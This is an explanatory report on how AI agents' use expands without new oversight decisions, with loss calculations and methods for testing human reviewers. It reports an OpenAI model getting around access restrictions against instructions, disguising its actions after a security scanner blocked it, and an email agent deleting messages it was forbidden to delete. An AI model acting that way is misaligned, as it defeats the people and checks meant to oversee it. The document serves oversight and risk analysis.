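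Yue moved the agent to more valuable data, and much more of it, without changing its oversight. Because the case involved one person and her own email, it doesn't show how an organisation comes to skip a decision. The task, as described, was also no riskier than before. Yue had forbidden the deletions, so they were overreach by the agent, but they did more harm because she had extended its use.

Organisations should find this kind of expansion easier to detect than most. An agent needs a connection to the live database before it can read real customers' records, and organisations usually record the date of that connection. If the latest approval predates the connection and covers only test data, someone skipped the decision about whether the agent should use real data.

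### Drafts that people stop reading

If an agent drafts messages and a person sends them, the person is an approval gate only as long as they read the drafts. Breeanna Whitehead, a consultant who builds AI systems for executives, told Goldman about a client who wanted to fully automate messages to investors. The agent drafted well but couldn't sense when a funder was losing interest, so a human still decided whether to send each email. If that person, tired or reassured by months of good drafts, starts sending them unread, the client has the full automation that Whitehead advised against. An access review would find nothing wrong, because the agent still has no permission to send anything.

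Timing is the clearest sign that employees have stopped reading the drafts. A 300-word email takes most people about a minute to read, so an employee who sends one six seconds after opening it hasn't read it. The share of drafts sent unedited is weaker evidence, because it also rises when the drafts improve. Average times can mislead, because one draft left open over lunch can offset dozens of instant approvals. A better measure is the number of messages sent too fast for anyone to have read them, compared with the number in the first month after the agent was approved, when people were probably still paying attention.

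### Systems that start to rely on the output

An agent's output can become more consequential because of how others use it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies illustrate this with a hypothetical procurement agent that has broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. The organisation evaluates those permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Over time, other agents come to rely on its outputs and trust its actions implicitly. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's privileges to modify contracts and approve payments. The attack triggers no alerts, and the logs look legitimate because every action carries a trusted agent's identity.

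The scenario is invented, so it isn't evidence that this happens, but it does show how a single assessment goes out of date. Even if the procurement agent's permissions had been right on the first day, the organisation couldn't have assessed its effect on agents that didn't yet depend on it. The scenario leaves out the part of scope creep where someone deliberately gives an agent riskier work. The procurement agent has excessive access from the start, and an attacker causes the harm.

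The same dependence can cause harm without an attacker, as when a purchasing system acts on an agent's stock reports. Suppose the marketplace's stage 1 agent labels each conversation for monthly statistics, with labels such as "parcel lost", and the finance team later connects that label to automatic refunds. The supervisor's existing check may miss any resulting harm, because she reads the agent's replies and has no reason to check the labels.

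When more people and systems come to depend on an agent's work, its mistakes can also become harder to undo. Shi and DiFranzo give the example of a coding agent whose changes a team can reverse through version control. But by the time someone reverses a change, automated systems may have acted on it and outsiders may have copied a public release. An organisation that chose a weekly audit because it could always roll changes back should therefore check what now happens between a change and its rollback.

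It is hard to tell from an agent's own logs when a new system has started reading its output, because the logs record what the agent wrote but not necessarily who read it. Giving each system that reads the output its own login helps, because someone then has to request access for each new system, and whoever grants it can ask what the system will do if the agent is wrong.

### Higher limits and larger volumes

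Someone usually has to raise a monetary limit, but volume can grow simply because the business does. As volume grows, reviewing a fixed number of actions covers a smaller share of them. Approval gates also weaken, though this is less obvious because every action still gets an approval. A reviewer who spends eight hours a day on 20 requests has 24 minutes for each, but only 2.4 minutes if there are 200. In both cases the organisation could report that a human approved 100% of payments, so it should also track the time available per approval.

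If Yue's explanation is right, volume removed the instruction her check depended on, which is worse than weakening the check. A volume limit in the approved-use record should therefore cover the size of each job as well as the number of jobs. A test at the largest permitted size can show whether instructions and stop commands still work.

When an agent's limit is a sum of money, payments just below it are worth checking as well as those above it. If many of the marketplace's refunds fall between €480 and €500, customers may be claiming the maximum, or someone may be splitting larger refunds. Two refunds of €450 on one order come to €900, although each is within the agent's authority. Adding up refunds per order and per customer will reveal splitting, whether it comes from fraud, a helpful employee or the agent.

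### Remembered approvals and fewer prompts

A saved approval can cover much more than the request that prompted it. Suppose the marketplace's agent asks to correct a seller's phone number, and the supervisor clicks "always allow". If the system stores this as permission to use the tool that edits seller accounts, the agent can also change bank details without asking. Her choice was reasonable given the request she saw, but she may never discover how much she allowed, because the only visible effect is that the prompts stop.

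A fall in the number of approval prompts is ambiguous, since the agent may be doing fewer things that need approval. Matching actions to approvals is more reliable. The auditor lists every change of bank details in the past month and looks for its approval. Any change without one went through on a stored permission or without a gate. She can then find out who granted the stored permission, when, and in response to what request.

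Some of this expansion comes from settings that nobody revisits. Shi and DiFranzo recommend checking whether permissions expire, whether someone can revoke them, and whether the agent has only the tools it needs. Standing permissions appear to be common. In Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* (2026), most organisations relied on them or on periodic policy reviews. Product defaults need checking too, since an update that changes "ask every time" to "ask once" would remove approvals for every team that had never chosen a setting.

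### Better models and longer tasks under the same monitoring

Longer tasks give errors more chances to occur before anyone checks the work. Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer, told Goldman that a system with 95% accuracy on individual steps becomes chaotic over a 20-step workflow. If errors were independent and never corrected, about 36% of such runs would be free of mistakes (0.95^20). Agents do correct some of their errors, so the real figure may be higher. Even so, a check designed for three-step tasks may be inadequate for a task with 20 steps.

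Checks on individual actions also work less well on long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes limited internal use of a model designed to work on its own for very long periods. Many of the usual controls treat each action separately, blocking it if the rules forbid it and asking the user if it is sensitive. OpenAI found that each step could look acceptable while the sequence led to an outcome nobody would have approved.

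In one case, OpenAI told the model to post the results of an experiment only to the company's Slack. The model instead followed the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on, which were to submit results on GitHub, and spent an hour getting around restrictions on outside access to do so. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it and used the method. In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security scanner blocked an attempt, the model disguised what it was doing.

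OpenAI notes that earlier models would stop and return to the user when they met a restriction. Their lack of persistence had worked as an extra, unintended safeguard, which disappeared with the new model. Any organisation that upgrades its agent's model could lose the same protection, and its approved-use record probably won't mention it. After an upgrade, the organisation can check whether the agent hands fewer problems back to people or makes more attempts after a system has refused it.

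OpenAI paused internal access because its existing evaluations hadn't captured this behaviour. It then built new evaluations from the incidents and trained the model to remember instructions better during long sessions. Forgetting instructions resembles the weakness Yue suspected in OpenClaw. OpenAI also gave users a better view of what the model had done. The main addition was a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions so far. If the model seems to be bypassing a constraint, the monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

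OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It says they caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and missed only low-severity ones, but it gives no counts and assigned the severity ratings itself. Others might have given a higher rating to one of its low-severity examples, a command that would have tried to end every process the model had permission to stop, had it not timed out.

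OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. On 18 August, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it was strengthening its monitoring further. It cited a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence that a forthcoming model might reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyber capability.

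The July account supports the claim that a more persistent model can defeat oversight that worked for its predecessors. The individual incidents were overreach, since the model acted against its instructions. OpenAI kept access limited, noticed the problem, stopped, and made a new decision before resuming, so the episode was not scope creep in full. An organisation with no one watching for such behaviour might have kept using the model under the old controls.

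### What the surveys measure

Reliable figures on how often organisations expand an agent's use without a new decision are hard to find. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* reports survey results from October 2026 on 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, 70% of whom have given AI responsibility for decisions and actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier. This figure doesn't measure how many did so without a new decision. The article names no sponsor, but the only person it quotes about the findings is Raghu Nandakumara, a vice-president of Illumio. Illumio sells software for containing security breaches and probably commissioned the survey.

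The 70% figure measures delegation. A company that used to approve every refund by hand would answer yes to the survey if it had tested its agent, measured the errors, written a new record and moved small refunds to a sample audit. It would also answer yes if it had switched off the approval prompts during a busy week. So would a company that had introduced a new agent, with a proper assessment, for work that used to need a person's approval. To measure failure to reassess, the survey would have needed a question about whether anyone made a new oversight decision before the approvals ended.

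A more relevant result from the same survey is that 62% agreed they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. This suggests that many organisations start with inadequate oversight, but it doesn't show what they do when an agent's work changes later. Nandakumara says organisations don't want to disrupt a useful workflow, so they plan to restrict the agent once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". This could explain why inadequate oversight persists as the work changes, and it fits the way surplus permissions accumulate. However, it is his opinion, and his company sells such restrictions.

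Delegation can also be a deliberate policy. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, 53% of organisations said they let agents work autonomously on low-risk tasks and have people review riskier actions. This is sensible if someone reclassifies the tasks when they change, but the figure doesn't show whether organisations do so. The same survey found that only 11% automatically block an agent that exceeds its scope, while 38% require human approval and 24% require a log entry. Where an organisation only logs the breach, the expansion will continue until someone reads the log.

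An organisation can check whether an agent's use has expanded without a new decision by listing every kind of action that needed a person's approval a year ago and no longer does, then looking for the decision that ended each requirement. If it finds a changed setting but no decision, the original approval of the agent's use is no longer a reason to trust the current oversight.

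## Calculating what the old oversight misses at higher stakes

An auditor who finds that nobody made a new oversight decision still has to explain to the head of support how much that matters. The old oversight can be far too weak even if the agent makes no more mistakes than it used to, because a mistake now does more harm and the weekly sample is less likely to include one.

### Expected loss at each stage

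The expected monthly loss is what an agent's mistakes would cost in an average month:

expected monthly loss = actions × error rate × share not stopped or reversed × loss per error

Banks estimate credit losses in much the same way, by multiplying the probability that a borrower defaults by the amount at stake and the share of it they can't recover. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) adapts that calculation to agents. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a framework for deciding whether to deploy AI systems, multiplies the chance of a failure by the chance that it causes harm despite the controls and by the severity of the harm. Multiplying the result by the number of actions per month gives a monthly figure. Nobody has tested the framework in practice, but this part of it follows from the definition of an average. The severity has to be the average loss among errors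 that got through, which will be lower than the average among all errors if reviewers tend to stop the largest ones.

Suppose the marketplace's agent gets 1% of its actions wrong at every stage and, for simplicity, that nobody stops a wrong action or recovers any of the loss. A wrong answer about a parcel costs €2, mostly in staff time. Business has grown since the January approval, and the agent now gives 20,000 answers a month, which is already over the limit in its approved-use record. The 100 conversations the supervisor reads each week are now about 2% of the total, down from 5%. The table applies the same 2% sampling rate to refunds and bank changes.

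| | Stage 1: order-status answers | Stage 2: refunds | Stage 3: bank-detail changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions a month | 20,000 | 3,000 | 400 |
| Wrong actions | 200 | 30 | 4 |
| Loss per wrong action | €2 | €150 | €8,000 |
| Expected monthly loss | €400 | €4,500 | €32,000 |
| Actions in a 2% sample | 400 | 60 | 8 |
| Chance that the sample includes a wrong action | 98% | 45% | 8% |

The agent makes one bank change for every 50 answers, yet the bank changes lose 80 times as much money. Since it keeps its earlier duties at stage 3, its total expected loss is €36,900 a month, and 87% of that comes from fewer than 2% of its actions. A dashboard would show an overall error rate of 1% throughout. The agent would have to get no more than one bank change in 8,000 wrong to bring the loss from those changes down to the original €400.

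In practice the marketplace would recover some of the loss. Nagaraj and Lee calculate the recoverable share as the chance that someone detects the harm in time, multiplied by the chance that they can then remedy it. If staff noticed half of the wrong refunds in time and got the money back in 60% of those cases, they would recover 30%, and the stage 2 loss would fall to €3,150. By the same calculation, the sample audit can recover little at stage 3. The supervisor sees only 2% of the wrong bank changes, so even if the banks reversed every one she found, she would save an average of €640 out of €32,000.

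### Why the same audit finds less

A 2% sample has a 98% chance of missing any given wrong action. If the agent makes four wrong bank changes in a month, the chance of missing all of them is 0.98^4, or about 92%. If it gives 200 wrong answers, the chance of missing them all is under 2%. The supervisor may be just as careful at stage 3, but she has far fewer errors to come across.

At every stage, she sees on average one of every 50 wrong actions. Fifty wrong answers take about a week to accumulate and cost €100, fifty wrong refunds take about seven weeks and cost €7,500, and fifty wrong bank changes take more than a year and cost €400,000. An organisation that audits a fixed percentage of actions will therefore take longest to learn about its rarest errors, which may also be its most expensive.

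To restore the 98% chance of including an error, the supervisor would have to check about 12% of refunds and 62% of bank changes. If a more accurate agent got only 0.1% of bank changes wrong, the expected loss would fall to €3,200 a month, but errors would be harder to find, because a 2% sample would include one only about once in ten years. These figures also assume that the supervisor recognises every error she reads, so accounting for her measured catch rate would lower the chance of detection further.

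The old oversight is also slow, because the supervisor reads the previous week's conversations and an engineer may need another week to confirm and fix a fault. In those two weeks, the stage 1 agent gives about 93 more wrong answers, which cost less than €200. The stage 3 agent makes almost two more wrong bank changes, which cost about €15,000, and the marketplace may already have paid the impostors.

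*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a proposal for insuring agents, ranks financial transactions among the hardest actions to reverse because someone else usually has to cooperate. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) also notes that the software running an agent can't undo a payment or refund on its own. A bank may return some of the money if the marketplace calls within hours, so assuming no recovery is probably too pessimistic for errors that staff notice at once, but it is more realistic for errors they notice after two weeks.

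Nagaraj and Lee go further and prove that, in their model, detecting irreversible harm afterwards can't bring it within acceptable limits, however much an organisation spends. The proof assumes that reviewers can't intercept the action beforehand. The marketplace could let them do so by adding an approval gate, but changes would be slower and take more staff time.

### What a clean record proves

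The head of support may object that the 1% is invented and that nobody has yet found a wrong bank change. That clean record is evidence, and its strength is simple to calculate.

If an agent fails at a constant rate p, the chance that it completes n independent actions without a failure is (1 − p)^n. After n actions without a failure, the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%. For more than about 30 actions, the bound is close to 3/n. By Srivastava's exact figures, it takes 29 trials without a failure to bound the rate below 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%.

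So after 3,000 clean bank changes, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.1%. The marketplace makes 4,800 changes a year, so about five could be wrong, at a cost of about €38,000. The true rate may be much lower, but 3,000 changes are too few to show that, and even those take seven and a half months to collect at 400 a month. To keep the loss at €400 a month, the agent must get no more than one change in 8,000 wrong. Showing that it does would take 24,000 clean changes, or five years, and a new version of the model would restart the count.

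The actions also have to be known to be correct. The supervisor's sample includes only 60 bank changes in seven and a half months. Even if all 60 are correct, the failure rate could still be 5%, or 240 wrong changes a year. Complaints provide some further evidence, since a seller whose payout goes missing will probably ask where it is. But a buyer who receives too large a refund has little reason to report it, so an absence of complaints is much weaker evidence at stage 2.

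Unreliable systems often pass short trials. In *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a study of reusable robot skills, a skill passed testing only if it completed 100 episodes without a safety abort. A skill that aborts in 1% of episodes has a 37% chance of passing. One skill with no previous aborts did abort when the researchers later reused it. The same calculation applies to a customer support pilot of 100 bank changes.

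Srivastava recommends setting the highest tolerable failure rate before testing starts, to avoid reading too much into a short record. In his invented example, he sets the rate at 10%, and testers try 25 times to make a refund agent exceed its refund limit. No excessive refund goes through, but he treats the question as unresolved because 25 clean attempts can't rule out a failure rate above 10%. A team that hadn't set a maximum beforehand could decide that whatever failure rate 25 clean attempts could rule out was good enough.

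### Why clean refunds don't count towards bank changes

By stage 3, the marketplace may have thousands of clean refunds. Under the 3/n rule, a manager can add them to the total for bank changes only if refunds and bank changes have the same chance of going wrong, which is what the manager needs to establish. An agent that had completed 3,000 clean refunds and no bank changes would have the same record even if it were certain to get every bank change wrong.

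*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows that even a record on the same task can support very different conclusions. It considers tests of whether an agent could complete a dangerous four-step task. The agent tries each step ten times from a prepared starting point and fails every time, which here is the reassuring result. If any failure in deployment would send the agent back to the beginning, this record shows with 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 169 attempts. If the agent could keep its progress after a failure, the same record would support that claim for only ten attempts. Both results assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed in deployment than in the test, an assumption the test can't check.

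Experiments with agents give further reasons to test each kind of work separately. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models on τ-bench, which simulates customer service, and GAIA, which involves web browsing and working with files, repeating each task five times. Over 24 months of model releases, reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Recent models also became better at telling their successes from their failures on τ-bench, but not on GAIA. The comparison used only 26 customer-service tasks and one software setup per benchmark, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Still, a buyer who had seen only the τ-bench results would have been too optimistic about web browsing and file work.

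Rabanser and colleagues also separated kinds of error within the customer-service job. They checked whether agents charged or refunded the right amount, verified the customer's identity, blocked unauthorised changes and resisted attempts to get around policy. Wrong amounts were the most common violation for every model, although the newest models had far fewer violations overall. The marketplace's refund record mostly shows how well the agent handles amounts. A bank change involves no amount, so its safety depends largely on verifying identity.

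An agent's record may also fail to carry over because the new tasks are longer. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a study of 10,664 agent runs, found that success fell as tasks lengthened unless the task was trivial for the model. The decline was gradual in most combinations of model and task, but in some, a strong model stayed almost perfect up to a certain length and then deteriorated sharply. In those cases, an excellent record on shorter tasks would not have revealed the problem. The kind of task affected the decline almost as much as the choice of model. *Beyond pass@1* (2026), based on 23,392 runs, similarly found that reliability fell more than proportionally as tasks became more complex, with complexity measured by duration and subject area.

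Ord now thinks an agent's risk of failure falls as a task goes on (*Within-task hazards of AI agents*, 2026). He had earlier suggested, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), that an agent might have a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human. If so, we could predict the effect of task length from a single figure, the agent's half-life, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The agent would succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long.

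*Within-task hazards of AI agents* argues that comparing different tasks can't settle the matter. If every task had its own constant risk, the agent would fail early on the hard ones, and the average risk among the remaining tasks would appear to fall. Running the same task repeatedly can separate the two explanations. Whichever is right, the marketplace should rehearse whole bank changes in a test system, many times each, instead of extrapolating from shorter jobs.

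The 1% error rate in the table may therefore be too low for stage 3. Suppose an answer takes two steps, a bank change takes eight, and at each step the agent has a 0.5% chance of making a mistake that makes the result wrong. It will then get about 1% of answers wrong but 3.9% of bank changes, and the expected loss at stage 3 will be about €126,000 a month instead of €32,000.

Some evidence does carry over. If refunds and bank changes both begin by finding the right customer account, using the same tool and instructions, clean refunds are evidence about that step, but not about whether the agent can spot a forged bank letter. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a framework from the AI company Scale AI, applies a similar principle to whole systems. It ties an agent's qualification to a particular workflow and oversight policy, and requires new test runs after a material change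 to the agent's tools or the cases it handles. The marketplace changed both the tools and the cases at stage 3.

### Where the calculation can mislead

An error rate depends on who makes the requests as well as on the agent. Suppose 12 of the 400 monthly requests for bank changes come from impostors, and the agent accepts four of them while handling every genuine request correctly. That gives the 1% in the table. If fraudsters hear about this and send 36 requests a month, the same agent will accept 12 of them, and the expected loss will triple to €96,000. For the same reason, 3,000 changes without an error would be little evidence about fraud if every request had come from a genuine seller.

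Attacks can also worsen several parts of the formula at once. Nagaraj and Lee simulated a customer-operations agent that came under attack in 3% of sessions. During an attack, the agent made more harmful errors, each error affected more accounts or money, and staff recovered less. Multiplying the separate averages gave an expected loss of $838 per session, but the true average was $1,775. Attacks accounted for 98% of the worst 1% of sessions. Nagaraj and Lee chose the inputs for illustration, so the exact ratio means little. The marketplace can still avoid the same underestimate by calculating losses from impostors separately from losses on ordinary requests.

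The 3/n rule also relies on failures being independent, but an agent's failures tend to cluster. *Beyond pass@1* cites an older τ-bench result in which OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of single attempts at retail tasks and succeeded eight times in a row about 25% of the time. If every attempt had an independent 61% chance of success, it would have succeeded eight times in a row only about 2% of the time. The model probably handled some tasks reliably and failed repeatedly on others. An agent could likewise process thousands of routine bank changes correctly and fail nearly every time a seller has just changed its company name.

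Chatrath and colleagues therefore count repeated runs of one case as a single case, and group cases that share a customer or account. If the marketplace's 3,000 clean changes were ten near-identical requests from each of 300 sellers, they might provide little more evidence than 300 independent changes. The upper bound would then be about 1%, or 48 wrong changes a year instead of five.

Treating dependent checks as independent leads to a similar mistake in estimating the share of errors that get through. If one check misses 10% of errors and another misses 20%, multiplying the rates suggests that only 2% will get past both. But the same convincing letter may get past both checks. Without evidence that the checks fail independently, Srivastava would allow for up to 10% getting through, five times as many.

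An average loss can also obscure rare, very large losses. Suppose 99% of wrong bank changes cost €3,000 and the other 1% cost €500,000. The average is still about €8,000. With 48 wrong changes a year, the marketplace would have about a 62% chance of avoiding a €500,000 loss in any given year. In a year without one, it would lose €144,000 instead of the expected €384,000, and might conclude that the estimate was too high.

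Insurers worry about the same pattern. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports signs that AI incidents are becoming rarer relative to usage while the largest losses grow. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* compares losses from 31 public events and finds the most extreme in automated financial decisions, such as the $460 million Knight Capital lost through erroneous automated trading in 2012. None of the 31 was an insurance claim involving an AI agent, so they indicate how large such losses can get but not how often agents will cause them.

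Srivastava therefore asks for a stressed loss alongside the average. This is the loss in a severe but plausible scenario, and calculating it doesn't require estimating the scenario's probability. At the marketplace, one forged document might fool the agent into changing the details of 40 sellers on the day before a payout. At €8,000 per seller, the marketplace would lose €320,000 before the supervisor opened her next weekly sample. The head of support can then ask whether the marketplace could survive such a loss, which is easier to answer than how often it will happen.

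Some harms don't belong in the financial total. Even at stage 1, a wrong answer could reveal a buyer's delivery address to someone she is hiding from, and €2 is far too low a value for that harm. At stage 3, a seller whose payout disappears may be unable to pay her staff, even if the marketplace reimburses her a month later. Srivastava records such harms separately, noting who would be affected, how badly, for how long and whether anyone could undo it. He also allows an organisation to prohibit an outcome, so that no saving elsewhere can justify it. If the marketplace prohibits revealing addresses, it has to test for that directly, because the agent could still reveal one even when the expected loss is low.

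## Testing whether human reviewers can still catch errors

The marketplace could respond to losses of this size by having a person approve each bank change before it takes effect, but this would prevent only the errors that the reviewer recognises. The marketplace may think it already has a suitable reviewer, because the support supervisor has checked the agent's work since stage 1. She would prevent the whole expected monthly loss of €32,000 only if she stopped all four wrong changes in an average month. If she stopped none, the marketplace would lose the same amount and also pay for her time.

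### What the riskier task demands of a reviewer

The supervisor has learned to spot a wrong delivery date from reading 100 conversations a week, but not a forged bank letter. IMDA says reviewers need expertise in the area they oversee, and warns that people who build software by describing it to an agent may be unable to judge whether the code is robust. BCG, a consultancy, suggests having a skilled claims adjuster review the work of an AI system that processes insurance claims.

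She also needs to see the evidence against a request, because AI systems tend to present only the evidence in favour. In an example from BCG, a system marks a permit application as complete because the form and both supporting documents are on file, although one document is incomplete. For a bank change, the agent might report that the seller's name and order history match but omit that the request came from a device the seller had never used.

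Thorough review takes time, and BCG notes that managers under pressure to meet efficiency targets may discourage it. Reviewers also need the authority to refuse. Dan Leiva, who runs an AI advisory firm, says in TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions* that nobody will stop a decision if doing so carries a penalty. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that reviewers also be able to pause a workflow, revoke an agent's access to tools and roll back staged actions. If the marketplace judges its support team on how fast it closes tickets, the supervisor has little reason to hold up a payout while she phones the seller.

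A reviewer with all of these advantages can still overlook scope creep. BCG observes that companies don't always brief reviewers on the boundaries of a use case, so reviewers concentrate on accuracy and let out-of-scope output pass. BCG gives no data for this, but it is plausible. Suppose the marketplace has approved its agent only for refunds, and the agent correctly changes a seller's bank details. A reviewer who checks only that the new account number is right will approve the change. She needs to see the exclusions in the approved-use record to notice that the agent shouldn't be changing bank details at all.

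### Whether supervising agents weakens the supervisor

A reviewer who is good at catching errors today may get worse at it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that extended use of AI weakens the abilities oversight requires ("oversight degrades the overseer"). When an agent does the work, people practise it less and know less about the state of each task. They also start approving the agent's work quickly because most of it is fine. This leaves them least prepared for the rare serious errors they are mainly there to catch.

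Automation bias and approval fatigue, which is losing attention after answering too many requests, both contribute to this decline. Sending reviewers fewer requests should reduce fatigue, but automation bias can still lead them to trust a wrong answer.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, by Mitchell and colleagues, is a position paper that draws on existing research and reports no new experiment. It cites Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "irony of automation", which observed that automating a job erodes the skills its operator needs when the automation fails. The most relevant recent study it cites is by Dhanorkar and colleagues, who found that experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Mitchell and colleagues also cite a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote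 essays with a language model. They describe this as initial evidence, and writing an essay differs from checking an agent's work.

This research makes a decline plausible, but it doesn't establish how quickly or how much people who review agents lose their skill. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) also complicates the argument. It reports that new Claude Code users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with 750 sessions of experience. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users had stopped approving every step and started watching for moments when they needed to intervene.

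That may be partly right, but users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Users who interrupt for these reasons are steering the work, which doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous action.

### How many errors people catch

The largest test comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in the result because it wanted to replace most of Claude Code's permission prompts with an automated check. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the check with human reviewers. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about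 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

The testers worked in a study environment with no project of their own to lose, so engineers protecting their own systems might do better. The decline over a session looks like approval fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared, so testers who rushed through many prompts may have been less careful from the start.

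In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from the 93% reported in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Most commands are probably safe, so most approvals are probably correct. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests they don't click through everything. But a user may reject a plan because she prefers another approach, so the rejection rate doesn't measure how well people catch errors.

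People who took more time also missed errors when the errors were harder to find. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six Python programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but contained a hidden defect. The researchers had told participants that these checks covered only basic functionality. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects (39%). In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five.

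Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although the beginner and advanced groups had only six and seven members. Experience with AI agents was not associated with success in fixing them. This does not support the idea that frequent use makes people worse reviewers, but a single session with 36 people could easily miss a gradual decline. The results do suggest that an organisation should choose reviewers for their knowledge of the work rather than their familiarity with the agent.

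There is less research outside coding. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied a web-browsing agent in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. In an early study, participants used it to compare the cost of annual passes and daily tickets for an aquarium, and ten of twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer. Another participant, who was ordering food, believed the agent's log, which recorded three items added to the basket when the browser showed only two. In a later study, participants often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable, which fits automation bias better than fatigue.

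In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a person working with a team of AI agents detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors made by one group of agents in three experiments. These figures can't be compared with the catch rates above, because the agents also caught errors themselves. The agents often diagnosed problems through code and logs, while the person checked whether the results made physical and scientific sense. A reviewer with specialist knowledge may therefore be more useful than another reviewer reading the same log.

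Coding studies are good evidence that approval can become a habit and that confident people miss errors, but the marketplace has to measure its own reviewers to find out what share of errors they catch. A coding agent may ask for permission hundreds of times a day, and the danger is often visible in the command itself. A reviewer of bank-change requests would see perhaps 20 a day and might be a trained fraud specialist, but a request may contain no sign that the sender is an impostor. Anthropic warns that its findings on Claude Code may not apply to other fields. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) adds that most research on overseeing AI is either conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks.

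### What override rate and response time can show

Besides the override rate, IMDA recommends tracking response time, since quick responses may be a sign of automation bias or fatigue.

A good reviewer and a poor one can have the same low override rate. Suppose the supervisor rejects four of the 400 bank changes in a month, or 1%. She may have caught all four of the agent's mistakes, or she may have caught four of 40 and let 36 wrong changes through.

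BCG proposes comparing the rejection rate with the error rate found in testing. If tests suggest that 20% of answers are wrong but reviewers flag only 5%, they are probably missing errors. This works if the tests cover the same work as the live system, but it works less well when errors are rare, because a low rejection count can occur by chance. If an average of four bank changes a month are wrong, even a perfect reviewer would reject one or none in about 9% of months.

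Very short response times can reveal that reviewers didn't read a request, but longer times don't prove that they reviewed it well. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, but some of the extra time presumably went on fixing the code. In the final study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants using the standard interface spent an average of 271 seconds on wrong answers they caught and 252 on those they accepted, too small a difference for a manager to tell the two groups apart by time.

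Trends are more informative than single readings. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether review time falls while approval rates stay the same, and whether review time doesn't rise when the agent's work becomes more complex. IMDA also recommends looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'. The marketplace should read such a reviewer's cases before drawing conclusions, because someone who rejects five times as many changes as her colleagues may be the only one checking properly.

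### Planting errors with known answers

An organisation can measure the catch rate directly by planting errors in the review queue and counting how many the reviewers stop. Because the organisation already knows which actions are wrong, the result doesn't depend on how accurate the agent is. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests using known bad outputs, synthetic failures and replays of near misses.

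At the marketplace, someone outside the review team could prepare 20 bank changes that reviewers should catch. Some would contain a forged letter, others a company name that differs from the seller's by one character. A few should be accurate but outside the approved use, such as a change for a type of account that the record excludes, to test whether reviewers check scope as well as accuracy. The cases should look like any other request and arrive at different times of day, including late in a shift.

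Suppose the reviewers stop 14 of the 20 planted errors. Their measured catch rate is 70%, but with only 20 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 46% to 88%. Reviewers with a true catch rate of 46% would stop 14 or more in only about one in 40 such tests. At a 70% catch rate, they would miss an average of 1.2 of the four wrong bank changes each month, losing €9,600. Across the interval, the monthly loss ranges from about €4,000 to €17,000. If the test used 100 planted errors and the reviewers caught 70, the interval would narrow to about 60% to 79%.

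The catch rate also helps to interpret the override rate. If reviewers normally catch 70% of errors and correctly reject seven real changes in a quarter, the agent probably made about ten errors and three got through. The table shows how to read the two measures together.

| Override rate on real actions | Catch rate on planted errors | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Low | High | The agent makes few errors of the kinds in the test |
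| Low | Low | Reviewers may be missing errors, so the low override rate is no evidence that the agent is accurate |
| High | High | The agent makes many errors, or reviewers reject too much |
| High | Low | Reviewers are probably stopping sound actions and missing wrong ones |

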